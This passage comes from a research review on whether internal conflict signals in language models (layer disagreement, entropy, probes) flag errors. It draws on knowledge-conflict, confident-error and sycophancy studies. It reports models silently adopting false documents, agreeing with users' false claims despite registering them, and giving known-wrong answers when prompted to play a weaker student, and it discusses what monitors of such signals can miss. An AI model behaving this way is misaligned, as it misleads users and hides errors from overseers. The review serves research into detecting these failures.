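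Realistic documents can disagree in less obvious ways. Yang and colleagues collected 5,781 examples of six types of conflict, including misinformation, claims that were true at different times, and arguments with a faulty step. A model can handle some of these well without choosing between incompatible answers. Two diagnoses may both be correct but differ in how specific they are, and a good summary of a political dispute should present both positions.

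The researchers found signs of the different types of conflict at different depths in the models' hidden states. But models did not always handle the conflicts they registered well. On conflicts caused by faulty arguments, the best of seven models identified the right answer only 44.3% of the time. The order of the passages also mattered. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct summarised documents about different things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured influence on the summary.

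### When memory contradicts itself

Conflicts within memory are harder to study because researchers rarely know exactly what a model encountered in training. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) therefore created such conflicts by generating biographies of 2,000 invented people and giving half of them a second biography that changed one fact, such as the university they had attended. They trained one copy of GPT-2 XL on all the biographies and another without the contradicting ones. They then prompted both copies to complete sentences about the people and used the logit lens to track entropy across the layers.

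Entropy fell at about the same rate in both copies until layer 40 of 48. After that, it kept falling towards 0 in the copy with consistent training data, but rose towards 1 in the other copy as competing answers gained probability. Three other models showed the same late divergence.

In the experiments on memory and context, the conflict signal peaked in the middle layers, but here the conflict became visible near the final layers. Low entropy at the output may therefore be better evidence that memory does not contradict itself than that memory agrees with the prompt. The comparison is inexact because the studies used different measures, and the competing fact may have been present before layer 40 in a form that the logit lens could not show.

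To test which layers affected the outcome, Pham and colleagues copied attention activations from the consistent model into the conflicted one and counted how often its answer switched. The most effective layer was always among the last few. The effect was weaker when they repeated the test with facts about real entities and events, again introducing the contradictions through extra training. In Qwen3-4B, copying activations into the most effective layer switched 58.6% of answers about invented people but only 27.4% of those about real entities. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 21.4% and 14.1%.

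This may be partly because fewer heads specialised in just one of the competing answers when the entities were real. Both answers had probably appeared many times in the models' original training data, in contexts the researchers could not control.

The researchers also looked for a general mechanism for resolving such conflicts. They selected heads that were important in at least half of the cases, but changing these heads switched only 3% to 29% of answers about real entities, depending on the model. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the more strongly activated circuit determines the answer. Their search was fairly coarse, so a shared mechanism may still exist. If none exists, a monitor is unlikely to find one place in the model where all conflicts show up.

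### What a calm final layer can hide

A model can represent a conflict internally and still answer with high certainty. In Llama3-8B, the probes could still detect the contradiction in the late layers, but a measure based only on output probabilities might miss it.

The timing of a measurement also matters within a long response. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026) describes a detector that checks every token for conflict, because conflict becomes active at very few of them. A measurement taken only at the final answer could miss all of those tokens.

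The competing answer may sometimes hardly form. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, studied models that process both text and images. They gave the models a false statement about a person, building or artwork, then asked a question that identified the subject by name or with a picture. When asked where a building was, Gemma-3-12B gave the country it had memorised in 2% of cases when the question used the building's name and 83% when it used a picture.

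The difference came from how early the model could connect the question to the false statement. With a name, attention in the early layers made this connection and suppressed the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that normally retrieve stored facts. When the researchers blocked this attention, the models shifted strongly towards their memorised answers. Restoring the feed-forward blocks' earlier outputs removed most of the shift. A picture takes more layers to identify, so the suppression comes too late and the model retrieves the fact as usual.

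This could make a model show little internal conflict when it accepts a false document. If early layers suppress the retrieval of "Canberra", later layers may show little competition between "Canberra" and "Sydney", even though the model would answer "Canberra" without the document. This remains a prediction because Paraselli and colleagues measured which answer the models preferred, not how much the layers disagreed.

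A model that shows little conflict when it follows a document is often doing the right thing. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of football's World Cup. Argentina were champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match should accept a document that reports the new result. Its internal activity might look much the same if the document were false.

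The model can help by telling the user that the document contradicts what it remembers, but it often doesn't. Luo and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models could reliably recall. In multiple-choice tests, only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open-weight models mentioned it considerably more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user.

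In the most common failure, which the researchers call "silent adoption", a model follows the false document without mentioning a conflict. They describe this as a failure to register the conflict, but they examined only the models' text, so they could have missed a signal in the activations. False documents about psychology misled the models most often, and the models mentioned conflicts with these documents least often.

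## When low conflict counts as evidence of a problem

In most tests, a model that shows little conflict is more likely to be right. Treating low conflict as a warning requires a reason to think some inputs are exceptions and a way to recognise them in advance.

### Agreement usually goes with correctness

The best-known evidence concerns semantic entropy, which is low when a model's repeated answers to a question all mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and tasks, and it predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which also counts differences in wording, averaged 0.691. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across three families of models and sizes from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

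Xie and colleagues had four models reason step by step about true-or-false questions, and found that the models' layers typically agreed less when the reasoning led to a wrong answer. One logic puzzle asked whether Polly, a "jompus", was amenable. Mistral-7B followed the puzzle's rules to the right answer in the attempt where its layers agreed most (0.875). In the attempt where they agreed least (0.656), it made up a rule and got the answer wrong.

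The researchers then combined 40 attempts at each question by weighted vote, giving more weight to attempts with more agreement between layers. This was 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points more accurate than relying on a single attempt, but only 0.6 to 1.7 points more accurate than an unweighted vote. Layer agreement fell when the models reasoned step by step, even though this generally improves accuracy. A low agreement score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with answers to similar prompts.

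Newer studies of the layers have similar results. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) used the logit lens to measure a model's confidence at intermediate layers. Confidence differed most between right and wrong answers at the final layer, but a similar difference appeared several layers earlier. The detector in *TriLens*, which uses the entropy at every layer, outperformed ICR Probe on all 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, the detector is a small neural network that learns whatever pattern of entropies separates good answers from bad ones, so its success does not show that lower entropy is always better.

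The rule also holds for agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports 8,000 runs by four models. On tasks where a model's runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, accuracy was 82–87%, compared with 41–65% on tasks where they followed four or more. Difficulty explains part of this gap, because hard tasks cause both errors and variation. On easy tasks alone, the gap was 16.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 6.8 for GPT-5 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which got more than 90% of them right whether or not its runs were consistent.

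Written hesitation also fits the pattern. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) found that a small reasoning model's wrong responses contained twice as many "thinking tokens" (words such as "wait") as its right ones. Some of that difference may come from length, since wrong responses are often longer.

### Errors that come with agreement

Agreement among a model's repeated answers to the same question is more reassuring for some models and questions than for others. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found only a weak link between this agreement and accuracy, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Agreement was least useful for the most consistent frontier model. Its answers largely agreed on 77% of questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, but the model was wrong on 48% of those questions.

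Errors without conflict between samples may matter more as models improve. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. In larger Qwen and Llama models, self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, while other errors were much rarer. If that trend continues, a growing share of errors will be self-consistent. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for the other errors and 0.36–0.54 for the self-consistent ones. The low figures are unsurprising, because the researchers had selected those errors for complete agreement.

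Semantic entropy also does poorly at detecting errors that reflect common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied it to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. Training a model to predict its own accuracy may not solve the problem either. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), models trained this way on mathematics problems gave confidence ratings that were closer to the consistency of their answers than to their accuracy.

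In these studies, low conflict does not reliably indicate a correct answer, but it does not indicate an error either. Two other studies found that low conflict can be a bad sign. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested six models on clinical questions and scored how faithful their stated reasons were. The more consistently a model gave the same answer, the less faithful its reasons tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.466. One explanation is that the model has a stable shortcut to the answer and makes up the reasons afterwards. This finding concerns the quality of the explanation, though, and a shortcut can still lead to the right answer.

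In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that responses to hard mathematics and science questions were more often wrong when more of the model's predictions settled early. They used the logit lens to find the layer at which the prediction for each token came close to its final form, and called a token "deep-thinking" if this happened only in roughly the last 15% of layers. They then sorted the responses into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and compared the groups' accuracy. Across 32 combinations of model and question set, the correlation between this share and accuracy averaged 0.687 and was negative only twice. In the same responses, however, low entropy at the output was associated with correct answers, with an average correlation of 0.571.

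Late settling is not necessarily conflict, and it may also depend on the kinds of token in a response. In one example, words such as "and" settled early, while numbers after an equals sign settled late. A strong correlation across five group averages is also little evidence of how well the measure would sort individual responses. Still, the result suggests that a lack of internal revision can be a bad sign when a problem needs work.

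### The argument for a warning sign

The case for treating low conflict as a warning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. On some inputs, a sound computation shows conflict on a given measure.
2. On those inputs, certain failures prevent or remove that conflict.
3. Therefore, on those inputs, a low reading on that measure makes failure more likely.

The argument relies on expected conflict, the amount of conflict that an honest, competent computation would normally show on a given input. A reading is suspicious only if it falls well below that amount. If C(x) is the reading on input x, and μ(x) and σ(x) are the mean and standard deviation for sound computations on similar inputs, then

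shortfall = (μ(x) − C(x)) ÷ σ(x)

Suppose a ten-layer model is asked for Australia's capital. In sound computations, an average of 0.5 earlier layers disagree with the final answer, with a standard deviation of 1, so a count of zero is only half a standard deviation below average. Now suppose a user insists that the capital is Sydney. When the model corrects the user, an average of four earlier layers disagree with the final answer, again with a standard deviation of 1. If the model instead agrees with the user and no earlier layers disagree, the count is four standard deviations below that average.

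Bayes' rule turns such differences into probabilities:

odds of failure after a low reading = odds before × P(low | failure) ÷ P(low | sound)

The table applies it to 1,000 computations of each kind, using illustrative numbers. On ordinary questions, 10% of answers are wrong, and low readings occur with 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. When a user asserts a falsehood, the model adopts it 20% of the time, and low readings occur in 5% of sound computations and 50% of those that adopt the falsehood.

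| | Ordinary questions | User asserts a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Sound computations with a low reading | 720 of 900 | 40 of 800 |
| Failures with a low reading | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Chance of failure before any reading | 10% | 20% |
| Chance of failure after a low reading | 20 ÷ 740, about 3% | 100 ÷ 140, about 71% |
| Chance of failure after a high reading | 80 ÷ 260, about 31% | 100 ÷ 860, about 12% |

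A low reading predicts a lower failure rate in one column and a higher one in the other. If a researcher mixed the two sets of computations, the overall failure rate would be 15%, and the rate among those with a low reading would be about 14%. The measure would look useless even though it was informative in both settings. A study that averages over all kinds of prompts could therefore miss a warning sign.

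The 71% depends heavily on how rarely sound computations give low readings. If 20% of them gave low readings instead of 5%, the chance of adoption after a low reading would be 38%. If half of them did, a low reading would carry no information and the chance would stay at 20%.

### When unanimous witnesses become less convincing

There is a formal precedent for the idea that agreement can be suspicious. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, considered a police line-up in which every witness picks the same suspect. They assumed a 50% prior chance of guilt. In a fair line-up, each witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But a small proportion of line-ups, c, are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and then each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not they are guilty. After n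 unanimous identifications,

P(guilty) = [c × 0.9ⁿ + (1 − c) × 0.52ⁿ] ÷ [2c × 0.9ⁿ + (1 − c) × (0.52ⁿ + 0.13ⁿ)]

If 1% of line-ups are biased, the probability of guilt rises from about 79% after one identification to 94% after three, then falls to about 88% after five and 59% after ten. It never reaches 95%. A long run of identifications is unlikely in a fair line-up, even if the suspect is guilty, so it is evidence that the line-up was biased. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

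Gunn and colleagues relate this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. Its panels for most capital cases had 23 judges. Conviction required at least 13 votes, but if all 23 judges voted to convict, the defendant went free. The researchers' model supports the rule, although the judges would have talked to each other, so their votes were not independent.

A model's repeated answers have a similar weakness because they all come from the same weights. If training has taught it a falsehood, ten matching answers can all be wrong, just as ten witnesses can all pick the wrong person from a biased line-up. Gunn and colleagues show the same limit in software. One test for prime numbers wrongly passes a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so k repetitions should reduce the error rate to at most 4⁻ᵏ. But if a hardware fault with probability f makes the program pass every number,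 the error rate can't fall below f, however often the test runs.

A second model is a more useful check if it makes different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

In the line-up, though, a long run of identifications moves the probability of guilt back towards the original 50%, never below it, because the bias affects innocent and guilty suspects equally often. If four in five biased line-ups involved an innocent suspect, the same run would push the probability towards 20%. Low conflict likewise becomes a warning only if whatever removes the conflict is more common in failures than in sound computations. If it is equally common in both, it only makes agreement less informative.

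### Do people notice when they are biased?

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011), in *Biased but in Doubt*, gave 247 students questions in which a stereotype pointed to one answer and the group sizes to another. In one example of this kind, a psychologist randomly picks Jo from a group of 995 women and 5 men. Jo is finishing an engineering degree and likes cruising with friends, loud music and beer. The description suggests a man, but the group sizes make a woman more likely. In control questions, the researchers switched the group sizes so that they agreed with the stereotype.

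The students answered only 20% of the conflict questions correctly, compared with 95% of the control questions. Yet when they gave the stereotyped answer to a conflict question, they were about 10 percentage points less confident than on the control questions. A second experiment found a similar drop with a different kind of question. According to *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*, other studies found that biased reasoners also take longer on conflict questions and show more activity in brain regions associated with detecting conflict.

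Confidence dropped by about 10 points among adolescents with an average age of 16, but only 4 points among those with an average age of 13. On the first question of the stereotype test, the younger group showed no drop, with 83% confidence in wrong answers to conflict questions and 82% on the controls. The older group's figures were 67% and 82%. These averages come from groups of fewer than 30, but they fit the researchers' view that the ability to detect such conflicts develops during adolescence.

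Critics dispute what people are detecting. De Neys and colleagues acknowledge that the students might have weighed two arguments and found one slightly stronger, without recognising an error. Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, argue that experimenters can be wrong about which questions cause conflict. For example, experimenters usually class the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" as a conflict between belief and logic, because its conclusion is believable but its logic is invalid. But many people find this form of argument convincing, so they have no conflict to detect.

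In the experiment, participants were more confident about invalid arguments that the usual method classes as conflicts (72 out of 100) than about those it classes as free of conflict (66). The second group included arguments with the same persuasive form but an unbelievable conclusion, and people probably felt conflict over these. A researcher who relied on the usual labels would have wrongly concluded that conflict raised confidence.

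### Objections to the premises

One objection to the first premise is that competent reasoning might show no conflict, even on inputs that seem to call for it. A model that knows Australia's capital well might reject "Sydney" without visible conflict. Evidence from humans gives this objection some support. In the first experiment by De Neys and colleagues, students who answered their first conflict question correctly were about as confident as those who answered a control question. On that measure, biased reasoning showed more conflict than sound reasoning, which is the opposite of the pattern the argument depends on.

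But the students rated their confidence after they had settled on an answer. An earlier brain-imaging study by De Neys and others measured people while they worked on such questions, and found signs of conflict whether the final answer was right or wrong. Language models may be similar, since the signal of a contradiction in Llama3-8B peaked in the middle layers. A measure taken there might satisfy the premise even if one taken at the output does not. Researchers have to check whether the premise holds for each measure and each kind of input.

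Low conflict readings also need a suitable baseline. Kosourikhina and Handley found that people's confidence depended much more on whether they accepted a believable conclusion than on whether the argument was valid. A language model may likewise have less conflict when it agrees with a user than when it disagrees, whoever is right. A test for sycophancy should therefore include cases where the model agrees with a user who is correct. If those cases show just as little conflict as agreement with a false claim, the low reading is a sign of agreement rather than failure.

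One objection to the second premise is that failures often leave conflict in place. Biased adults have doubts, and during thrashing a model can give a wrong answer while the right one is still active. The signal would therefore miss some failures, but this does not refute the argument. In the illustrative calculation, half of the computations that adopt the falsehood still show conflict, but a low reading is strong evidence of failure because it is ten times as common in failures as in sound computations.

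Conflict could also plausibly disappear through the early suppression of stored facts that Paraselli and colleagues found in image-and-text models. The younger adolescents suggest it could disappear even when the knowledge is present, if the check comparing that knowledge with the answer is weak. Neither example shows how often conflict disappears when language models fail, and the rate may well differ between sycophancy and deception.

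### How much an absence can show

Even if both premises are true, a low reading may be very weak evidence. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated the general point in 2009 with fossils. If finding an intermediate fossil would favour the hypothesis that two species share an ancestor, failing to find one must count at least slightly against it. But if such fossils rarely survive, failing to find one counts very little against it.

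A measure that rarely finds conflict has the same limitation. Suppose it detects conflict in 5% of sound computations and 1% of failures. Detecting conflict is then five times as likely in a sound computation as in a failure, but detecting none is only about 1.04 times as likely in a failure as in a sound computation (0.99 ÷ 0.95). Detecting none would therefore raise a 20% chance of failure to 20.7%.

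Some measures of conflict barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), small models often had almost no token entropy, whether they were right or wrong. In one example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with "D", which was wrong, and its token entropy was zero to three decimal places. Five further samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. Repeated sampling from such a certain prediction should almost always give "D", so the two measurements probably used different settings.

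Researchers can estimate how often a measure of internal conflict misses real conflict by testing it on known cases. They could give a model passages that contradict facts it learned in training, use a well-tested probe to confirm that the contradiction is present in its activations, and count how often the measure detects it. If the measure usually reads low on these passages, its low readings on other prompts are very weak evidence that conflict is absent.

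## Confident errors

A model may name Sydney as Australia's capital with 95% probability for one of three reasons. It may never have learned the capital and produced the best-known city instead. It may have learned the wrong answer from its training data. Or it may have learned that the capital is Canberra, in the sense that it reliably gives that answer when asked plainly, but still answer "Sydney" in this case.

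The last case is the most useful for studying conflict, because the model has a true answer that the false one could conflict with. Asking the question plainly several times identifies this case but does not separate the other two. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model knows the answer and whether it is certain. When the model is certain but doesn't know the answer, the paper calls the error an "uninformed guess", whether the model memorised a falsehood or made something up.

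### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

The main evidence that models can be certain of a wrong answer despite knowing the right one comes from *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, in which Simhi and colleagues used trivia questions with short answers. To test whether a model knew an answer, they showed it three solved examples, then the question, and collected six responses. They generated one by taking the most probable token at every step and the other five by sampling with some randomness. They counted the model as knowing the answer only if it consistently gave the correct one in exactly the right wording.

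The *HACK* experiments used the same procedure, and few questions got a mix of right and wrong answers. On the TriviaQA question set, models got all six answers right for about 66% of questions and all six wrong for about 30%.

The researchers then added a short preamble and one solved example before the known questions. In the "Child" preamble, a student asks for help with a big school project. In the "Alice-Bob" preamble, which contains a few spelling mistakes, two students, Alice and Bob, take a hard test that they only need to pass. Alice is smarter, and Bob answers the questions. The researchers discarded 10–45% of the apparent errors because the answer might have been a synonym or a near match.

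In *HACK*, instructions to be truthful caused errors on 4–12% of known questions, almost as many as the Alice-Bob preamble (4–14%). For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". These instructions don't ask the model to play a weaker student, as the Alice-Bob preamble does, so the errors are less likely to be deliberate.

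Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: first-token probability, its lead over the second token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated errors from right answers, using equal numbers of each. With the natural proportions, errors would be rare, so the best threshold would be lower and more errors would count as certain. Even with the stricter threshold, 10–40% of the errors counted as certain.

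*HACK* repeated the measurement with 56 more natural prompts, such as ordinary requests for help, and found that 9–43% of errors were made with certainty. For Mistral-7B on the Natural Questions set, the share was about 40% by first-token probability and 20% by semantic entropy. Prompts of this kind made Mistral wrong on about 9% of the questions it knew, so it was wrong with certainty on roughly 4% of them by first-token probability.

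### The same errors come back

A threshold rarely separates two groups perfectly, so some errors would be classed as certain even if they were only the extreme end of the ordinary ones. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked whether the errors classed as certain occurred on the same questions under the Child and Alice-Bob preambles. They measured the overlap by dividing the number of questions in both sets by the number in either. For example, two sets of 100 questions with 43 in common have an overlap of 43 ÷ 157, or 27%.

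That was the overlap for Llama on TriviaQA, using first-token probability. Equally large random samples of errors overlapped by less than 4%. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 17%, compared with 3% for random samples. In the instruction-trained Llama, the gap using first-token probability was narrower, at 19% compared with 7%.

Some excess overlap is expected, because changing the preamble is less likely to change a wrong answer that the model strongly favours. But the confident errors still overlapped more than chance would predict when the comparison included only errors that both preambles had caused. So the confident errors seem to depend on the question and the model, and not just on an unlucky prompt. Different models went wrong on largely different questions, which suggests that a second model could catch many of these errors.

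Methods that rely on the model's own certainty catch far fewer confident errors. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues scored several methods of preventing wrong answers by the share of confident errors they caught. Prompting the model to reflect did worst. Methods based on sampling and entropy did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, as expected, since those errors were selected for the model's certainty. Probes on the activations at layer 15 did best, and performed almost as well on confident errors as on others. Training the probe on a mix in which 65% of the examples were confident errors improved on existing methods by 1–5%.

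### A calm output after a contest

All three certainty measures describe only the output, so they cannot rule out conflict in the middle layers. The right answer might have ranked first for most of the computation and fallen behind a wrong answer near the end.

In *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) produced a conflict that a monitor of output entropy alone would have missed. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct a five-digit code for each of 1,600 invented identifiers, using 53 different wordings. They then gave the model prompts containing a different code. Its output matched the memorised code about 77% of the time on the first digit, but agreement fell to near chance by the fifth. Output entropy stayed flat throughout, despite the interference between the two codes.

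There is indirect evidence that something similar happens in errors despite knowledge. *HACK* averaged a model's activations over right answers and over errors, then added the difference between the two averages to 48 attention heads while the model answered. This steering corrected 13–21% of errors on known questions, but only 5–7% on questions the model had failed all six times. The right answer was therefore recoverable for some known questions, but this does not show that it had competed with the wrong one, because steering could have activated an answer that played no part in the original run.

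The layer-15 probe has a similar limitation. It detects a difference between errors and correct answers, but that difference could come from a suppressed competing answer or from weaker recall. Neither study measured disagreement between layers, so neither shows whether confident errors involve unusually little internal conflict.

### Signals before the first word

A model's activations partly predict whether its answer will be right before it writes anything. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded activations at the last token of each question in open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They subtracted the average activation for questions the model later got wrong from the average for those it got right, and scored new questions along the resulting direction. Higher scores predicted right answers, though only weakly in early layers, and the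 predictions stopped improving around the middle of the network. As few as 160 training questions gave good results, and a direction found using TriviaQA also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals. When models answered "I don't know" without being told that they could, the score was usually low. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) also reports directions that separate correct from incorrect recall before the answer appears.

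The probe worked on simple sums but was close to chance on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, no matter how many trivia questions it was trained on. This may be because success on a word problem depends on steps the model has not yet carried out when it finishes reading the problem.

Combining this score with output certainty could help identify confident errors. If a model's activations predict failure but its answer has 95% probability, that certainty lacks the usual sign of knowledge. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did not test the probe separately on confident errors, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

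### A common association wins

A rival answer can drop out when the model gives too little weight to the word that calls for it. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The association between the country and its leader outweighed the word "singer". They call this knowledge overshadowing, and it can occur even when every statement in the training data is true.

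They trained models from scratch on artificial data in which two sets of statements shared most of their words but had different answers. The main measure was

R = (rate of the common answer when the rare condition applies) ÷ (rate of the common answer when the common condition applies)

If R is 0, the common answer never intrudes. If R is 1, the model gives it just as often in both situations, so the distinguishing words have no effect. The researchers varied P, the ratio of common to rare statements in the training data, from 2:1 to 100:1, and found that

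R(P) = α log(P ÷ P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants. Each tenfold increase in P therefore adds the same amount to R. R also rose with the logarithm of the model's size, and with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to the distinguishing words. Curves fitted to the artificial data predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary language with an average relative error of 8%.

Overshadowing suggests a practical test for missing conflict. When someone asks for a famous African researcher in machine learning, the word "African" should rule out many otherwise likely answers. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a detector that compares the model's predictions with and without such a condition. If the predictions barely differ, the condition had little influence, and the detector predicts an error before the model answers.

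Zhang and colleagues used the same comparison to correct errors. If X is the full prompt and X′ is the prompt with the overshadowed word masked, they rank most candidate answers y by

log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

This method favours answers that the masked word makes more likely. On one artificial test, it raised Llama-2-7B-chat's accuracy from 20.8% to 46.8%. Choosing the most consistent of several sampled answers lowered accuracy to 16.4%, perhaps because the samples shared the same bias. The study compared only output probabilities, so it cannot show whether the models never retrieved the rarer answer or retrieved it and then lost it.

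Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) examined models' internal processing in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, and their results come closest to showing that a false answer can form with as little internal conflict as a true one. A model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago can use that link to say correctly that he studied there or wrongly that he was born there.

The researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that it relied on what the model had learned about the subject. They called other errors "unassociated". LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

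| | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of existing detectors (LLaMA) | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusals after training the model to refuse such questions | 33% | 82% |
| Share of errors about the least popular subjects | about 1% | about 99% |
| Share of errors about the most popular subjects | about 29% | about 71% |

Associated errors and correct answers depended on the same parts of the network at the same depths. The similarity in attention arises partly because the researchers used attention to define the groups. But corrupting the representations of the subject and of the final token also had similar effects in both groups, and these were not part of the definition.

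Cheang and colleagues did not check whether the model knew the right answers, so the associated errors in their study may include falsehoods it had learned as well as errors it made despite knowing better. They also did not measure conflict directly. But if correct answers and associated errors come from the same process of recall, a measure of conflict would probably be low for both. A low reading would then show that the model had recalled something, which might be false.

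### Certainty with nothing to recall

A model can also be certain about something it has never encountered. When Liang and colleagues asked their adapted model about identifiers that were not in its training data, it produced five-digit codes, sometimes with almost no entropy. The original model had refused such requests.

They explain this by treating memory as a landscape with basins. Differently worded questions about a memorised fact produce similar final-layer activations, as if the model's state were settling into the same basin. They located each basin's centre by averaging activations across several wordings, then measured the distance from each new question's activation to the nearest centre. The average distance was 22 for memorised identifiers and 133 for unknown ones.

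Only some of the errors occur because an unknown question falls into a neighbouring basin and comes out with the neighbour's answer. In a two-dimensional map of 60 attempts, 31 ended up in a memorised region and 29 wandered. The first group had lower entropy, at 0.16 against 0.44. But when the researchers measured distances at the first digit, only 9 of 100 unknown identifiers showed signs of heading for a particular basin, and those were still far from it, at a distance of about 120.

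The invented codes matched memorised ones 17 to 21 times as often as chance would predict, yet only about 16% of the matching codes belonged to the nearest identifier. One adapter produced the code 95991 for two different unknown identifiers. The researchers conclude that these errors occur mainly because the model has no memory of the identifier and its output step has learned to produce codes. In these cases, the model can be certain of a wrong answer without having overridden a correct one.

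*Hallucination Basins* (2026) reports that simple factual questions lead to a single basin, while common misconceptions form several competing basins, each with high confidence. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) reports that a wrong path is stable once a model has entered it, while a correct path is easy to disturb. A measurement taken late in an answer could therefore show little conflict even if the outcome was undecided at the start.

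Distance to the nearest basin separated memorised from unknown identifiers perfectly, but this depended on how the model had learned them. With the same 1,600 identifiers but a single wording in training, the AUROC was 0.43. Liang and colleagues also report a perfect AUROC for the original model on 196 ordinary questions about countries. That test was generous because they computed the centres from the questions the model had answered correctly, so every right answer, and no wrong one, had its own centre. When they used only centres from questions about capitals to judge answers about languages, the AUROC fell to 0.17.

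### What low conflict adds

Simhi and colleagues found that, on known questions, right answers were more certain than errors at every threshold they examined. High output certainty therefore makes an error less likely but does not rule one out. The results on associations suggest that a low reading of conflict inside the model may be no better than output certainty at separating true recall from false.

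Low conflict would be a warning sign only if confident errors showed less conflict than equally confident correct answers. Researchers could test this with the Child and Alice-Bob preambles by comparing layer disagreement in the two groups. If the errors showed more disagreement, an ordinary conflict detector would be the better tool.

### Larger and newer models

Confident errors persist as models grow, and they may become more common. Liang and colleagues gave 12 models 1,500 TriviaQA questions each and counted wrong answers with an output entropy below 0.1. For the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 0.3% of errors fell below this threshold, or about 4 answers. For the 14-billion-parameter version, 21.2% did, or about 102 answers, even though it answered 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 18% for the smaller model.

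They explain the trend through the gap between the scores of the two leading tokens, before the model converts scores into probabilities. Entropy falls below 0.1 when this gap exceeds about 5. The gaps on wrong answers roughly follow an exponential distribution, so if their mean is Δ, the share of errors that are this certain is about

C = exp(−5 ÷ Δ)

The mean gap was 0.86 in the smallest Qwen model and 3.01 in the largest. These gaps imply shares of 0.3% and 19%, close to the measured shares. Size is not the only influence, since Mistral-7B reached 20.2% and the larger Falcon3-10B only 6.4%. Part of the increase may also reflect greater certainty in general, because a fixed entropy threshold becomes easier to pass as a model's probabilities sharpen.

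A model's activations contain some information about its errors that its output lacks. On the most certain errors, entropy had an AUROC of 0.54, while a probe on the activations had 0.75. The researchers infer from this that about a quarter of these errors leave no internal trace, but AUROC measures how well the probe ranks pairs of answers, so it doesn't imply any such fraction.

The largest model in the experiments on errors despite knowledge was Gemma-2-27B, which made its errors with about as much certainty as the 9-billion-parameter version. The probe that predicts success from the question alone worked best in the largest model tested, Llama 3.3 70B. For stronger models, the evidence on overshadowing consists of a few examples. GPT-4o correctly answered that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive, but it answered 50% when a longer description of the box surrounded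 the word "dead". All these models date from early 2025 or before, and they were mostly asked for short answers without written reasoning.

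## Sycophancy: whether the model registers the user's mistake

Registering that a user's claim is false and recalling the true answer are separate steps, and a model could do one without the other. If a user insisted that Australia's capital was Sydney, the model might recognise the error but never retrieve "Canberra". A measure of competition between answers would then be low, but a truth probe could still find a mismatch.

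Sycophancy is easier to study than most confident errors, because researchers know where the pressure came from and can remove it.

### Four accounts of the same reply

| Account | What happens inside the model | Conflict to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Registered but overridden | It represents the claim as false and agrees anyway | A truth probe disagrees with the reply |
| Late override | The true answer takes the lead, then loses it near the end | High disagreement between layers |
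| Early redirection | The user's claim steers recall before the true answer forms | Little disagreement between layers |
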